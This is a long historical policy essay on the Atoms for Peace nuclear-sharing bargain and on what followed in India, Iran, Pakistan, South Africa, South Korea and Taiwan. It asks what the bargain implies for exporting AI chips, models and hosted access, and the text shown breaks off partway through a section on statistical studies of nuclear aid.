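# Atoms for Peace as a Model for Sharing AI with Allies and Developing States

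## What Atoms for Peace was and how its bargain worked

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Over the next few years, American agencies and companies sent research reactors, uranium fuel and technical papers abroad and trained foreign scientists. In return, the receiving governments promised not to use this help to make weapons, agreed to let inspectors check, and faced a penalty if they broke the promise. This bargain has outlived the programme. Diplomats wrote versions of it into the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and some writers now propose it as a model for exporting artificial intelligence (AI).

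### Why Washington gave up secrecy

Before 1953 the United States responded to other countries' nuclear ambitions by refusing to share information or sell them anything nuclear. *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, Peter Lavoy's 2003 history for the Arms Control Association, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole field secret, including industrial uses, while Washington bought up uranium and thorium around the world. An attempt at international control stalled the same year. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June, would have created an international authority to inspect nuclear activities and punish violators, but the Americans wanted to keep their own bombs, nine at the time, until the system worked. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to keep it in an inferior position, and it refused to let foreigners control branches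 of its economy.

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. On 12 August 1953, Soviet engineers set off a device that released 400 kilotons, roughly 25 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Henry Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, notes that it failed as a true fusion weapon. But the United States had exploded a ten-megaton hydrogen device nine months earlier, according to the Eisenhower Library, and a Soviet equivalent was clearly coming. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that any American monopoly had ended several years before, and predicted that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

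If nuclear knowledge was going to spread anyway, withholding civilian help achieved less than it used to, and it had begun to hurt the United States politically. Moscow would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear assistance of its own. According to the Arms Control Association history, the policy changed mainly because American officials feared that the Kremlin would win a huge propaganda victory in the developing world.

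The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) supports this. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the meeting that the speech had transformed attitudes to the United States there, and that this was the way to win young leaders from all over the world over to the American side. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared the consequences if the Soviets got ahead. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, objected that it was "a cruel deception" to hold out cheap atomic power to countries without the technology to use it. Eisenhower was unimpressed and wanted the positive side of the programme stressed.

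The proposal also had a military motive, which historians weigh differently. The speech called for the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, to give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it in a kind of bank and allocate it to peaceful projects. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, treats the bank as a way to cap the Soviet arsenal without the inspections on Soviet soil that Moscow had already refused. Because the United States had far more material to spare, large contributions from both sides would have kept Moscow below the number of bombs it needed to knock out the hundred largest American cities. Lavoy more mildly describes the bank as a simple first step towards trust. The two readings are compatible, and Eisenhower did list reducing stockpiles among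 his aims.

The bank never worked as Eisenhower had proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union made no joint contributions, as Sokolski records, and both arsenals kept growing. Only the plan to supply nuclear technology to countries that had none survived.

### How a reactor relates to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. For a government starting from nothing, getting enough of it is usually the hardest part of building a weapon. The civilian nuclear industry uses the equipment needed to make either material.

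One route is enrichment. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need a few per cent and a bomb needs far more, but the same kind of plant can enrich uranium to either level.

The plutonium route starts inside a reactor, where a slow, controlled chain reaction gives off heat. Power stations turn that heat into electricity, while smaller research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. In both kinds of reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive, until somebody dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The civilian purpose of this step, called reprocessing, is to recover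 material for new reactor fuel.

A country that has only a reactor, and sends its spent fuel away, is still some distance from having a bomb. Adding a reprocessing plant brings it closer. In *Atoms for Peace Program*, William Potter asks how a policy can both promote nuclear energy and prevent the spread of weapons capability if the basic materials and technology are essentially the same.

Well before Atoms for Peace, a 1946 American government report had described the development of atomic energy for peace and for bombs as "interchangeable and interdependent" over much of their course. Soviet diplomats made the same point in private talks in March 1954, when they asked how spreading reactors that make plutonium would slow the spread of bombs. The NuclearPolicy101 notes concede that the Russians were right. Eisenhower's advisers had worked out how to protect the material in the bank, by diluting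 it until a thief would need a supertanker's worth for a single bomb, but they had not considered the plutonium that would accumulate in the power reactors the agency was meant to help build. A State Department study then recommended that the agency run fuel-making centres itself, so that developing countries would not need to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. But the agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do either.

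### From the 1954 Act to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Eisenhower's speech changed no law, and the law of 1946 still made it illegal to export almost everything he had offered. In August 1954, Congress replaced that law with a new Atomic Energy Act, and section 123 put the bargain into legal form for the first time (U.S. Congress, 1954). Before any cooperation could begin, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian nuclear agency, had to send the president a draft agreement in which the other government guaranteed that it would maintain agreed security standards. That government also had to guarantee that it would not use the material it received for atomic weapons, for research on them or "for any other military purpose", and that it would not pass material or secret data beyond its jurisdiction unless the agreement allowed it. The president had to find in writing that the agreement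 would promote American defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. The agreement then had to be before a congressional committee for thirty days. American officials still call these treaties 123 agreements.

Section 144 of the Act let the president authorise the AEC to give a partner secret data on uranium refining, reactor development and even the production of "special nuclear material", the statutory term for plutonium and enriched uranium. It barred only data on the design and fabrication of weapons.

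Section 123 created no inspectorate and set no penalties. The National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, added safeguards in a March 1955 policy paper. It said American officials should "ordinarily" require recipients to send used fuel to American plants, or to an acceptable international arrangement, for reprocessing, and to accept accounting and inspection.

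Two years later, in a secret report on the programme, State Department and AEC (1957) counted 43 bilateral agreements. American manufacturers had sold at least 15 research reactors to buyers in Brazil, Greece, Japan, West Germany and other countries. Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for foreign use. Research reactors ran on leased fuel. The AEC capped enrichment at 20 per cent, which it regarded as below weapons quality, except for small amounts for special purposes. It also offered to buy plutonium made in American-fuelled reactors at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, so operators had a reason to sell.

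The offer varied by country. Khalil, writing in the Good Energy Collective's *State of Play* (2023), complains that European countries were in line for modern power reactors while the global South received only research capability, and sees a colonial attitude behind the difference. This overstates the difference, since by 1957 American officials were discussing power agreements with Argentina, Brazil, India and Pakistan, among others. But all eight power agreements already negotiated were with industrial countries, and the effort in countries then called underdeveloped centred on basic training, research facilities and the use of isotopes in medicine and farming.

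The 1957 report found that no American official had yet carried out an inspection under any of the agreements, partly because no single country had received much enriched uranium. It also identified a gap in the policy, whose stated aim was to prevent diversion of the fissile material that the United States supplied. An "equally if not more important" problem now seemed to be the new fissile material that recipients would produce with American fuel and equipment. Soviet diplomats had raised this problem in 1954.

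Knowledge spread faster than equipment. The AEC opened a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in March 1955, and by February 1957 it had graduated 116 foreigners from 34 countries. Interested governments could also have 200 linear feet of books of declassified information. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans released hundreds of studies for it, and the French went further and disclosed what they knew about extracting plutonium from spent fuel. In December 1956 a revision of the secrecy rules allowed the release of everything essential to designing, building and running a civilian power reactor. Washington could stop a fuel shipment or let an agreement lapse, but it could not take back published papers or what physicists had learned at Argonne.

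The international agency proposed in the 1953 speech came into being on 29 July 1957, when the IAEA (1956) Statute entered into force. Little remained of the plan for a bank that would reduce the superpowers' stockpiles. The IAEA's two tasks were instead to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it could, that its assistance did not further any military purpose. For the second task it was to run safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect whether civilian nuclear material is moved to weapons. At first these covered only what the agency had supplied or arranged, plus anything governments asked it to inspect.

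American negotiators had proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors hand their spent fuel to the agency for safekeeping, which would have put the plutonium in it under the agency's control. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and the United States dropped the proposal rather than endanger the agency's creation. According to the NuclearPolicy101 notes, Congress heard at hearings in 1957 and 1958 that the remaining safeguards would probably detect a diversion only some time after it happened, and that as much as 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

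The last piece was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. By then France and China had tested bombs as well. Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others acquire any, and they undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it, with special regard to developing areas. Any party could now claim as a right what the United States had previously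 offered to partners it chose.

That right has no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) calls this a well-known loophole, because a country can come very close to possessing weapon-grade material without violating the treaty.

### Offer, promise, check and penalty

Each of these instruments contains the same four parts in a different strength, and the differences are easiest to see side by side.

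| | Agreements under the 1954 Act | IAEA Statute | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | Reactors, leased fuel, training, technical papers | Materials, equipment and expertise for approved projects | "Fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology |
| **Promise** | No military use of the material supplied; no passing it on | No military use of agency help | No nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives at all |
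| **Check** | Accounting and inspection, "ordinarily" | Inspection of agency projects, and of others on request | IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in the country |
| **Penalty** | None in section 123; the United States could stop supplying | Suspend help, take back materials and equipment, notify the UN Security Council | None of its own; a party may leave on three months' notice |

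The promise and the check grew much stronger between 1954 and 1968, but the penalty hardly changed. The first agreements made a government answerable for particular shipments, while the NPT makes it answerable for its whole civilian programme. Article XII of the IAEA Statute allows the agency to end assistance and withdraw what it or a member has provided if a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time. That threat matters to a country that still needs foreign fuel, but has little effect once the country has learned to build its own plants, so a supplier loses leverage as it delivers more of what it offered. Enforcement also depends on the will to enforce. The Arms Control Association history finds that American officials did not apply their own rules strictly and that other suppliers were laxer still, which let several recipients, including India, evade the controls.

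### What there is to share in AI

To run an AI service, a country needs several things at once, rather than one indispensable material that could be locked away. People in the industry call these things the layers of an AI stack. The lowest layer is chips, specialised processors that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the computing power, or compute, over the internet. Data is the text, images and records from which a model learns. The model is what the learning produces. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Security measures protect the weights and the users' data. Applications, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, are the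 layer most people see.

A supplier can export the whole AI stack or a single layer, and how much control it keeps depends on what it exports. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users abroad send it requests, so the supplier can keep records, refuse certain requests or close accounts. Exported chips are physical goods that an inspector could in principle count, but the owner decides what to run on them, and the same chips can run a translation service or a military planning tool. After delivery, the exporter's influence comes mostly from repairs, software updates and future orders. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the weights after release or monitor their use, because anyone can download, copy and alter them and run them on their own computers.

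The nuclear programme had rough counterparts to all three. Leased fuel was supposed to be returned, a reactor stayed where its owner had built it, and a declassified paper could not be taken back. The last comparison understates the problem for AI, because a downloaded model works as soon as someone has enough compute to run it, while a reader of a reactor manual still needed uranium, a building site and several years.

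Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear technology, and some refer to Eisenhower's programme by name, as in P. S. Roberts's *AI for Peace* (2019) and C. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). In both cases a leading country holds a technology that others want, has a rival ready to supply it instead, and fears what some buyers might do with it. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author examined the comparison and found an important weakness in it. AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, and verifying that an advanced system is safe is very difficult at present. This might make an Atoms for Peace bargain more dangerous for AI than it was for nuclear technology, because any civilian export may also be military help and no inspector could tell the difference. It might instead make the bargain less relevant, because a supplier without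 a scarce and controllable ingredient has little to offer in exchange for a promise and little to take away when a recipient breaks it. These two conclusions are in tension, since the danger is greatest if the supplier's help matters a great deal to the recipient, whereas the bargain is least relevant if that help hardly matters.

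## What individual countries did with nuclear help

India, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all received civilian nuclear help from Western suppliers after 1953, and each later gave American officials reason to suspect a weapons programme. India, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs. The United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan before they built any, and Iran's programme led to a decades-long international dispute.

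Histories of these countries can show how a reactor or a training course ended up serving a weapons programme. They cannot show how often this happened, since historians chose these countries because something had gone wrong. Answering that question requires statistical studies. The histories also cannot show what any of these governments would have done without foreign help.

### India

Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. On 28 April 1956 the Canadian government agreed to provide a copy of its NRX research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to the summary in Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, send experts and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials. A cinema newsreel, Learning on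 Screen's *Canada/India Atom Plant*, put the total cost at £5 million and said India would have complete control once the reactor was running. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, US.

The agreement left open whether Canada or India would supply the fuel. This mattered because CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could learn to make into fuel itself. If it did, no foreign government could stop the reactor by withholding deliveries.

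India promised Canada, which supplied the reactor, that it would employ "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes only. It separately promised the United States, which supplied the heavy water, to use that water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither promise, as Abraham and Ramana quote it, mentioned explosives. In the late 1950s American scientists were themselves planning to dig harbours with nuclear explosions, so the omission was less careless than it looks today.

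Canada had no right to inspect CIRUS either. A Canadian named Williamson explained why in a telephone call, according to an American official's note held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He said that his government had negotiated the 1956 agreement before anyone stressed safeguards, and that it could not add them to a supplementary agreement when the original had none. The American replied that when the United States found such a gap, it tried to close it the next time it amended the agreement or sold fuel. Canada probably could have tried this too. It was discussing a common safeguards system with the United States and Britain by September 1958, as a letter from the Canadian Mission to the IAEA (1958) records, and CIRUS did not start up until 1960. Canada did obtain safeguards on the power reactors that it later helped India build in Rajasthan, and the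 IAEA agreed in 1971 to administer them, but they did not cover CIRUS.

India needed a reprocessing plant to turn spent fuel into bomb material, and it built one next to CIRUS at Trombay, near Bombay. France had made the chemistry public at Geneva in 1955. NuclearPolicy101 lists India first among nine countries whose weapons efforts benefited from the exchange that followed. Indian scientists had also studied at American nuclear laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

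In May 1964 the US State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to, according to a declassified file reported by Business Insider India. The bureau based this on evidence that operators at Trombay were changing the reactor's fuel unusually often. Fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor yields plutonium better suited to weapons, and an operator with purely civilian aims has little reason to remove it early.

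By 1970 the United States and Canada were trying to settle by letter questions that their nuclear contracts with India had left open. State Department officials argued in a telegram published by the National Security Archive (1970) that peaceful nuclear explosives and weapons used indistinguishable technology, so India could not use American help to develop such explosives. The department delivered a formal warning in November. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau also warned India after it stopped releasing figures on plutonium production.

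Neither supplier said what it would do if India ignored the warning. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects the American records from the next two years. In February 1972 analysts correctly predicted that India would describe a test as peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements. In early March David Schneider, who ran the State Department's India desk, told a Canadian diplomat that any punishment would depend on whether a test violated those agreements. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger cared little about proliferation, and intelligence reporting on the subject declined during the 20 months before India's 1974 test.

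India exploded its device on 18 May 1974, and its foreign secretary telephoned the American embassy to announce a peaceful nuclear explosion. Schneider, by then the embassy's second-in-command, sent his ambassador a cable that day. The cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), said that if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, "we have a problem", because the Indians did not accept the American interpretation of the heavy-water agreement. Schneider also found "no dissimulation" in India's earlier public statements. According to *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (Sarkar, 2019), by the summer of 1976 the American government could no longer deny that its material might have contributed to the test.

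India used an ambiguity that its suppliers had accepted eighteen years earlier, without deceiving any inspector. Better inspection alone would not have helped, because India and its suppliers disagreed about what India's promise covered.

It is harder to say whether India would have built a bomb without CIRUS. Sarkar (2013), in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, uses French and British archives to show that France and India agreed to develop a reactor together in 1951, before Eisenhower's speech. During the negotiations, France offered technical information on purifying uranium in return for Indian minerals. If Canada had refused to supply CIRUS, India would probably have looked for a reactor elsewhere and might have got one on equally loose terms. But it is difficult to see how India could have tested as early as 1974 without the plutonium from CIRUS.

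### Iran, Pakistan and South Africa

In the other three countries, foreign suppliers contributed much less directly to weapons work. Iran signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957 that covered technical assistance, a lease of enriched uranium and joint research (Nikou 2010, *Iran Primer*). Ten years later a 5-megawatt American research reactor began operating in Tehran. The United States sent 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel with it, along with hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material (NTI, *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*). Iran sent young scientists to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Polskie Radio). In 1974 the Shah set a goal of roughly 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power and relied on American and European help to pursue it (Iran Watch, *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*).

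The hostile government that came to power in Iran's 1979 revolution inherited the Tehran reactor and many of the trained people. Although the reactor was under safeguards, Iranian scientists irradiated fuel pellets in it between 1988 and 1992 and carried out reprocessing experiments on them without declaring either activity to the IAEA.

The American-supplied reactor in Tehran was a poor source of bomb material. It could make at most 600 grams of plutonium a year, so it would have needed about a decade to produce enough for one weapon. Iran instead developed uranium enrichment, and bought equipment for it on the black market. NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities* reports the allegation that in 1993 Iran paid the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan $3 million for 500 unassembled centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and for related designs. Deccan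 Herald's *How the United States helped create Iran's nuclear program* notes that the Tehran reactor now plays no part in enrichment and describes its significance as mainly symbolic. The lasting result of the American programme was a body of trained people. India reportedly added to it in the 1990s by training Iranian nuclear scientists, so expertise passed from one recipient of Western help to another.

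Pakistan also began with civilian help. India TV's *Iran's nuclear ambitions started with a reactor sent from US* (2025) includes it among the countries to which the United States gave nuclear training and equipment. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided in early 1972 to pursue weapons, and Pakistan arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but France dropped the deal in 1978. Pakistan's first bombs used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch engineering company that served a European enrichment consortium, and he took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan then built an enrichment plant that was closed to IAEA inspectors. The foreign help that mattered most was the knowledge and designs that people brought back from working abroad, and much of it came from outside any Atoms for Peace agreement.

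The United States supplied South Africa with a research reactor, highly enriched fuel and training, but South Africa made the uranium for its bombs in its own enrichment plant, without inspection. It dismantled its six warheads in 1989, according to Carl Robichaud in Asterisk. Sokolski argues that setting up a "peaceful" reactor encouraged the early weapons ambitions of both Pakistan and South Africa. The reactors preceded the bombs in both countries, but neither country's first bombs contained material from them. The reactors contributed by giving scientists experience and governments a reason to employ them, which is much harder to measure than a shipment of plutonium.

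### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean president Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s after Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the American response through declassified cables. Park reportedly told journalists that he had instructed scientists to build bombs by 1977. His government was negotiating for Canadian power reactors, whose spent fuel was easier to divert than that of the usual American design, and for a French plant that could extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

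South Korean officials insisted that the French plant was for study and research, and asked why they could not have what Japan had. In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador argued to the American deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, that the plant was too small to matter. Ingersoll replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, a point the ambassador called "devastating". That much plutonium would have been enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

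The suppliers worked together. Canada would sell its reactor only if South Korea ratified the NPT, and Park ratified it in April 1975, largely for that reason according to Canadian diplomats. Canada also insisted on a say over any reprocessing of the reactor's fuel. France did not object to cancelling the sale of its reprocessing plant as long as somebody reimbursed the manufacturer. American officials did not think safeguards on the French plant would be enough, because South Korea could later renounce them and keep the plutonium, according to a memorandum at the National Security Archive.

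Park gave up the French purchase in 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. Some of the work continued, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Han (2020) records in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* that the research institutes involved survived until 1982, when the government of a later president, Chun Doo-hwan, dissolved them.

Taiwan got closer to a source of plutonium, since Canada had already sold it a research reactor of the same model as CIRUS. In 1972 American intelligence agencies estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, and judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test one. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how the United States confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In September 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all reprocessing-related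 activities. Within months American officials learned that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. An inspector then found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover.

In March 1977 the United States made demands of Taiwan that went well beyond the NPT. Taiwan was to put all present and future nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States, suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to America and avoid any work that Washington considered relevant to explosives. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted. When the Americans raised suspicions of secret enrichment in 1978, he complained that they were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

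In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute and one of the CIA's agents there, disappeared while on holiday with his family. American officials then visited the site and found a hot cell that violated earlier understandings. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but Washington insisted that it dismantle the cell and shut down the reactor.

Nuclear supply gave Washington part of its leverage over both governments. An American team warned Taiwan in 1973 that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and in 1977 Taiwan's atomic energy chief was in Washington to discuss the licence for its first nuclear power reactor. But both governments depended on the United States for their defence, and this probably counted for more. Burr attributes American influence over Taiwan to its position as "strategic protector", and contrasts it with Washington's inability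 to change the direction of India's and Pakistan's programmes. The same dependence led both governments to want a bomb, because they feared that the United States would withdraw.

### Four routes from civilian help to weapons

Civilian help could serve a weapons programme by providing bomb material, supplying equipment, training people, or giving a government an innocent explanation for buying something it wanted for weapons. The table gives the route that mattered most in each country.

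| Recipient | Main route | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| India | Material | Plutonium from the Canadian reactor, which ran with American heavy water |
| Iran | Trained people | Scientists educated abroad and experience at the Tehran reactor; enrichment equipment came from elsewhere |
| Pakistan | Trained people | Training and work in the West, followed by an enrichment plant without inspection |
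| South Africa | Trained people | Research experience, followed by an enrichment plant without inspection |
| South Korea | Cover for purchases | A reprocessing plant ordered for "study and research", never delivered |
| Taiwan | Equipment | A Canadian research reactor and a laboratory able to separate small amounts of plutonium |

A supplier can deal with some of these routes better than others. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and Taiwan eventually had to give up its spent fuel. A supplier can refuse to deliver equipment, as France did in South Korea and Pakistan. It can also recognize a false cover story if it knows enough about the plant to calculate the output, which is how Ingersoll won his argument. Suppliers had no such remedy for training, and in the three countries where trained people mattered most, the original agreements largely did not cover the later weapons-related plants.

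The routes also overlapped. India could use the plutonium from CIRUS only because it had chemists who knew how to extract it, and a Korean reprocessing plant would have been useless without spent fuel from a reactor.

### How competition loosened the terms

France, an American ally, was the supplier that most often offered sensitive nuclear technology on easy terms, although Eisenhower's officials had feared that the Soviet Union would win friends with nuclear aid if the United States held back. French scientists had resented being shut out of wartime and postwar nuclear secrets, and Indian scientists wanted to catch up with the West. British officials disliked the partnership that followed between the two countries, and according to one file that Sarkar quotes, it was desirable to "wean" the Indians away from France.

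In 1963, India chose American reactors with partial safeguards for its Tarapur power station, although France had offered reactors without any. The American offer included a favourable loan from the Export-Import Bank. A supplier could therefore persuade a buyer to accept inspection by offering better financial terms than a rival that did not require it.

France was less strict about nuclear exports in the early 1970s. When it negotiated the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, exporters had not yet agreed on rules for such sales. A French official told the Americans that safeguards in South Korea would cover only the reprocessing plant.

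The Soviet Union was stricter about hardware than American officials had feared. It sold India only technology under safeguards and privately tried to discourage the 1974 test, according to research summarised by the National Security Archive. But it did not criticise the test afterwards because it valued good relations with India. When Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment as a punishment, the Soviet Union supplied replacements. Competition between suppliers therefore weakened the penalty for testing as well as the conditions of sale. India knew before the test that it might lose American and Canadian assistance, and having another possible supplier made that risk easier to accept.

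### Tighter rules after 1974

India's test made the main exporters willing to coordinate. In 1975 the United States brought them together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association that published common export guidelines in 1978. The guidelines aimed to keep civilian exports out of explosives programmes and facilities closed to inspectors. The group worked mainly by denying buyers a less demanding seller. As an early result, France backed down over South Korea.

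France was divided over India's nuclear test. Its atomic energy commission congratulated India by telegram, while its foreign ministry began renegotiating contracts to keep India from using French technology in another test. India's ambassador in Paris advised his government to accept the stricter safeguards readily, arguing that if France gave India lax terms, it would give Pakistan the same for its reprocessing plant. France abandoned the contract for the Pakistani plant in 1978 but kept the decision quiet because it feared a backlash at home, where the nuclear industry wanted export orders.

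The United States Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. It required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. It also obliged the United States to end nuclear exports to any such country that exploded a nuclear device or worked towards making weapons, whereas the 1954 Act had left the penalty to officials' discretion. Burr describes the 1978 Act as a club that American officials could use in dealing with Taiwan. India was a harder case because it already had a contract.

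### Tarapur and the price of cutting off supply

Tarapur, north of Bombay, had two American-built reactors of 210 megawatts each. Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would supply their low-enriched uranium for thirty years. India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there and to accept safeguards on the American fuel. India could not yet make enough of this fuel itself, so the United States had much more leverage over Tarapur than any supplier had over CIRUS.

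The new law gave India until September 1980 to open all its nuclear establishments to inspection, but India refused. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the lower house of parliament that a domestic American law could not retroactively change an agreement with the force of a treaty (Parliament of India, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). Fuel deliveries had already slowed. President Jimmy Carter had told India's parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come (statement to the Parliament of India, 1978), but American regulators later refused to license further shipments.

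In June 1980, President Carter overruled objections and approved two shipments of nuclear fuel to India. The House of Representatives voted to stop him, but the Senate let the shipments through by two votes. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, had urged Congress to continue supplying India even though it had broken the spirit of its earlier promises. If the United States stopped, he said, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations under the 1963 agreement and might extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had.

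Even so, American fuel supplies ended after 1980. In April 1981 American negotiators suggested ending the agreement amicably, and in July 1982 they proposed that France take over as supplier with everything else unchanged. *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (Rajya Sabha, 1982) records Rao's explanation of the negotiations to India's upper house. France did not object to India reprocessing the spent fuel, a right that the United States disputed, but wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993. India rejected that condition.

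France eventually supplied Tarapur's fuel. As the agreement neared its end, France decided to stop, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), and China and later Russia supplied the station instead. The French arrangement preserved the safeguards at Tarapur, which Christopher had wanted to protect. But it also meant that India never had to choose between inspection of all its facilities and electricity from Tarapur.

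The dispute still reduced India's generating capacity. An American embargo on spare parts led operators to cut the reactors' output from 210 to 160 megawatts each, Business India (1993) reported, a loss of almost a quarter. The embargo affected a civilian power station but could not affect CIRUS or the reprocessing plant at Trombay. India did not accept full-scope safeguards or join the NPT, and in 1998 it tested several nuclear weapons. The American law may have deterred other countries from following India, but its effect on India's weapons policy is hard to detect.

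The United States also faced a deadline. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief, argued that India was already claiming the right to use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons. The plutonium in the spent fuel would last for thousands of years, but by 1993 there would be no fuel deliveries left to suspend, so the brief urged Washington to threaten suspension at once.

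In 2005 President George W. Bush reversed the policy and promised to seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India, including fuel for Tarapur. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to place the civilian ones under safeguards, which left its weapons programme outside inspection. To protect itself against another fuel cutoff like the one at Tarapur, India also negotiated a US commitment, in the agreement that followed, to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel. India's foreign secretary said in 2008 that the reserve could last for the lifetime of the reactors. American officials replied that the assurances would not protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test. In September 2008 a spokesperson for India's ruling party said the reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries ended cooperation after a test.

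## Statistical studies of whether peaceful nuclear help spread weapons

Political scientists have studied how often civilian nuclear help led to weapons by compiling tables in which each row describes one country in one year. Each row lists the nuclear help the country had received by then, characteristics such as its wealth and whether it had a dangerous rival, and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a weapon that year. Researchers can then check whether these events were more common among countries that had received help than among similar countries that had not.

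The main studies disagree, largely because they counted different things as help. Some counted signed agreements, some counted bomb-making technology, and one counted power stations.

### Cooperation agreements

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann made the broadest argument against programmes like Atoms for Peace in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help often considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

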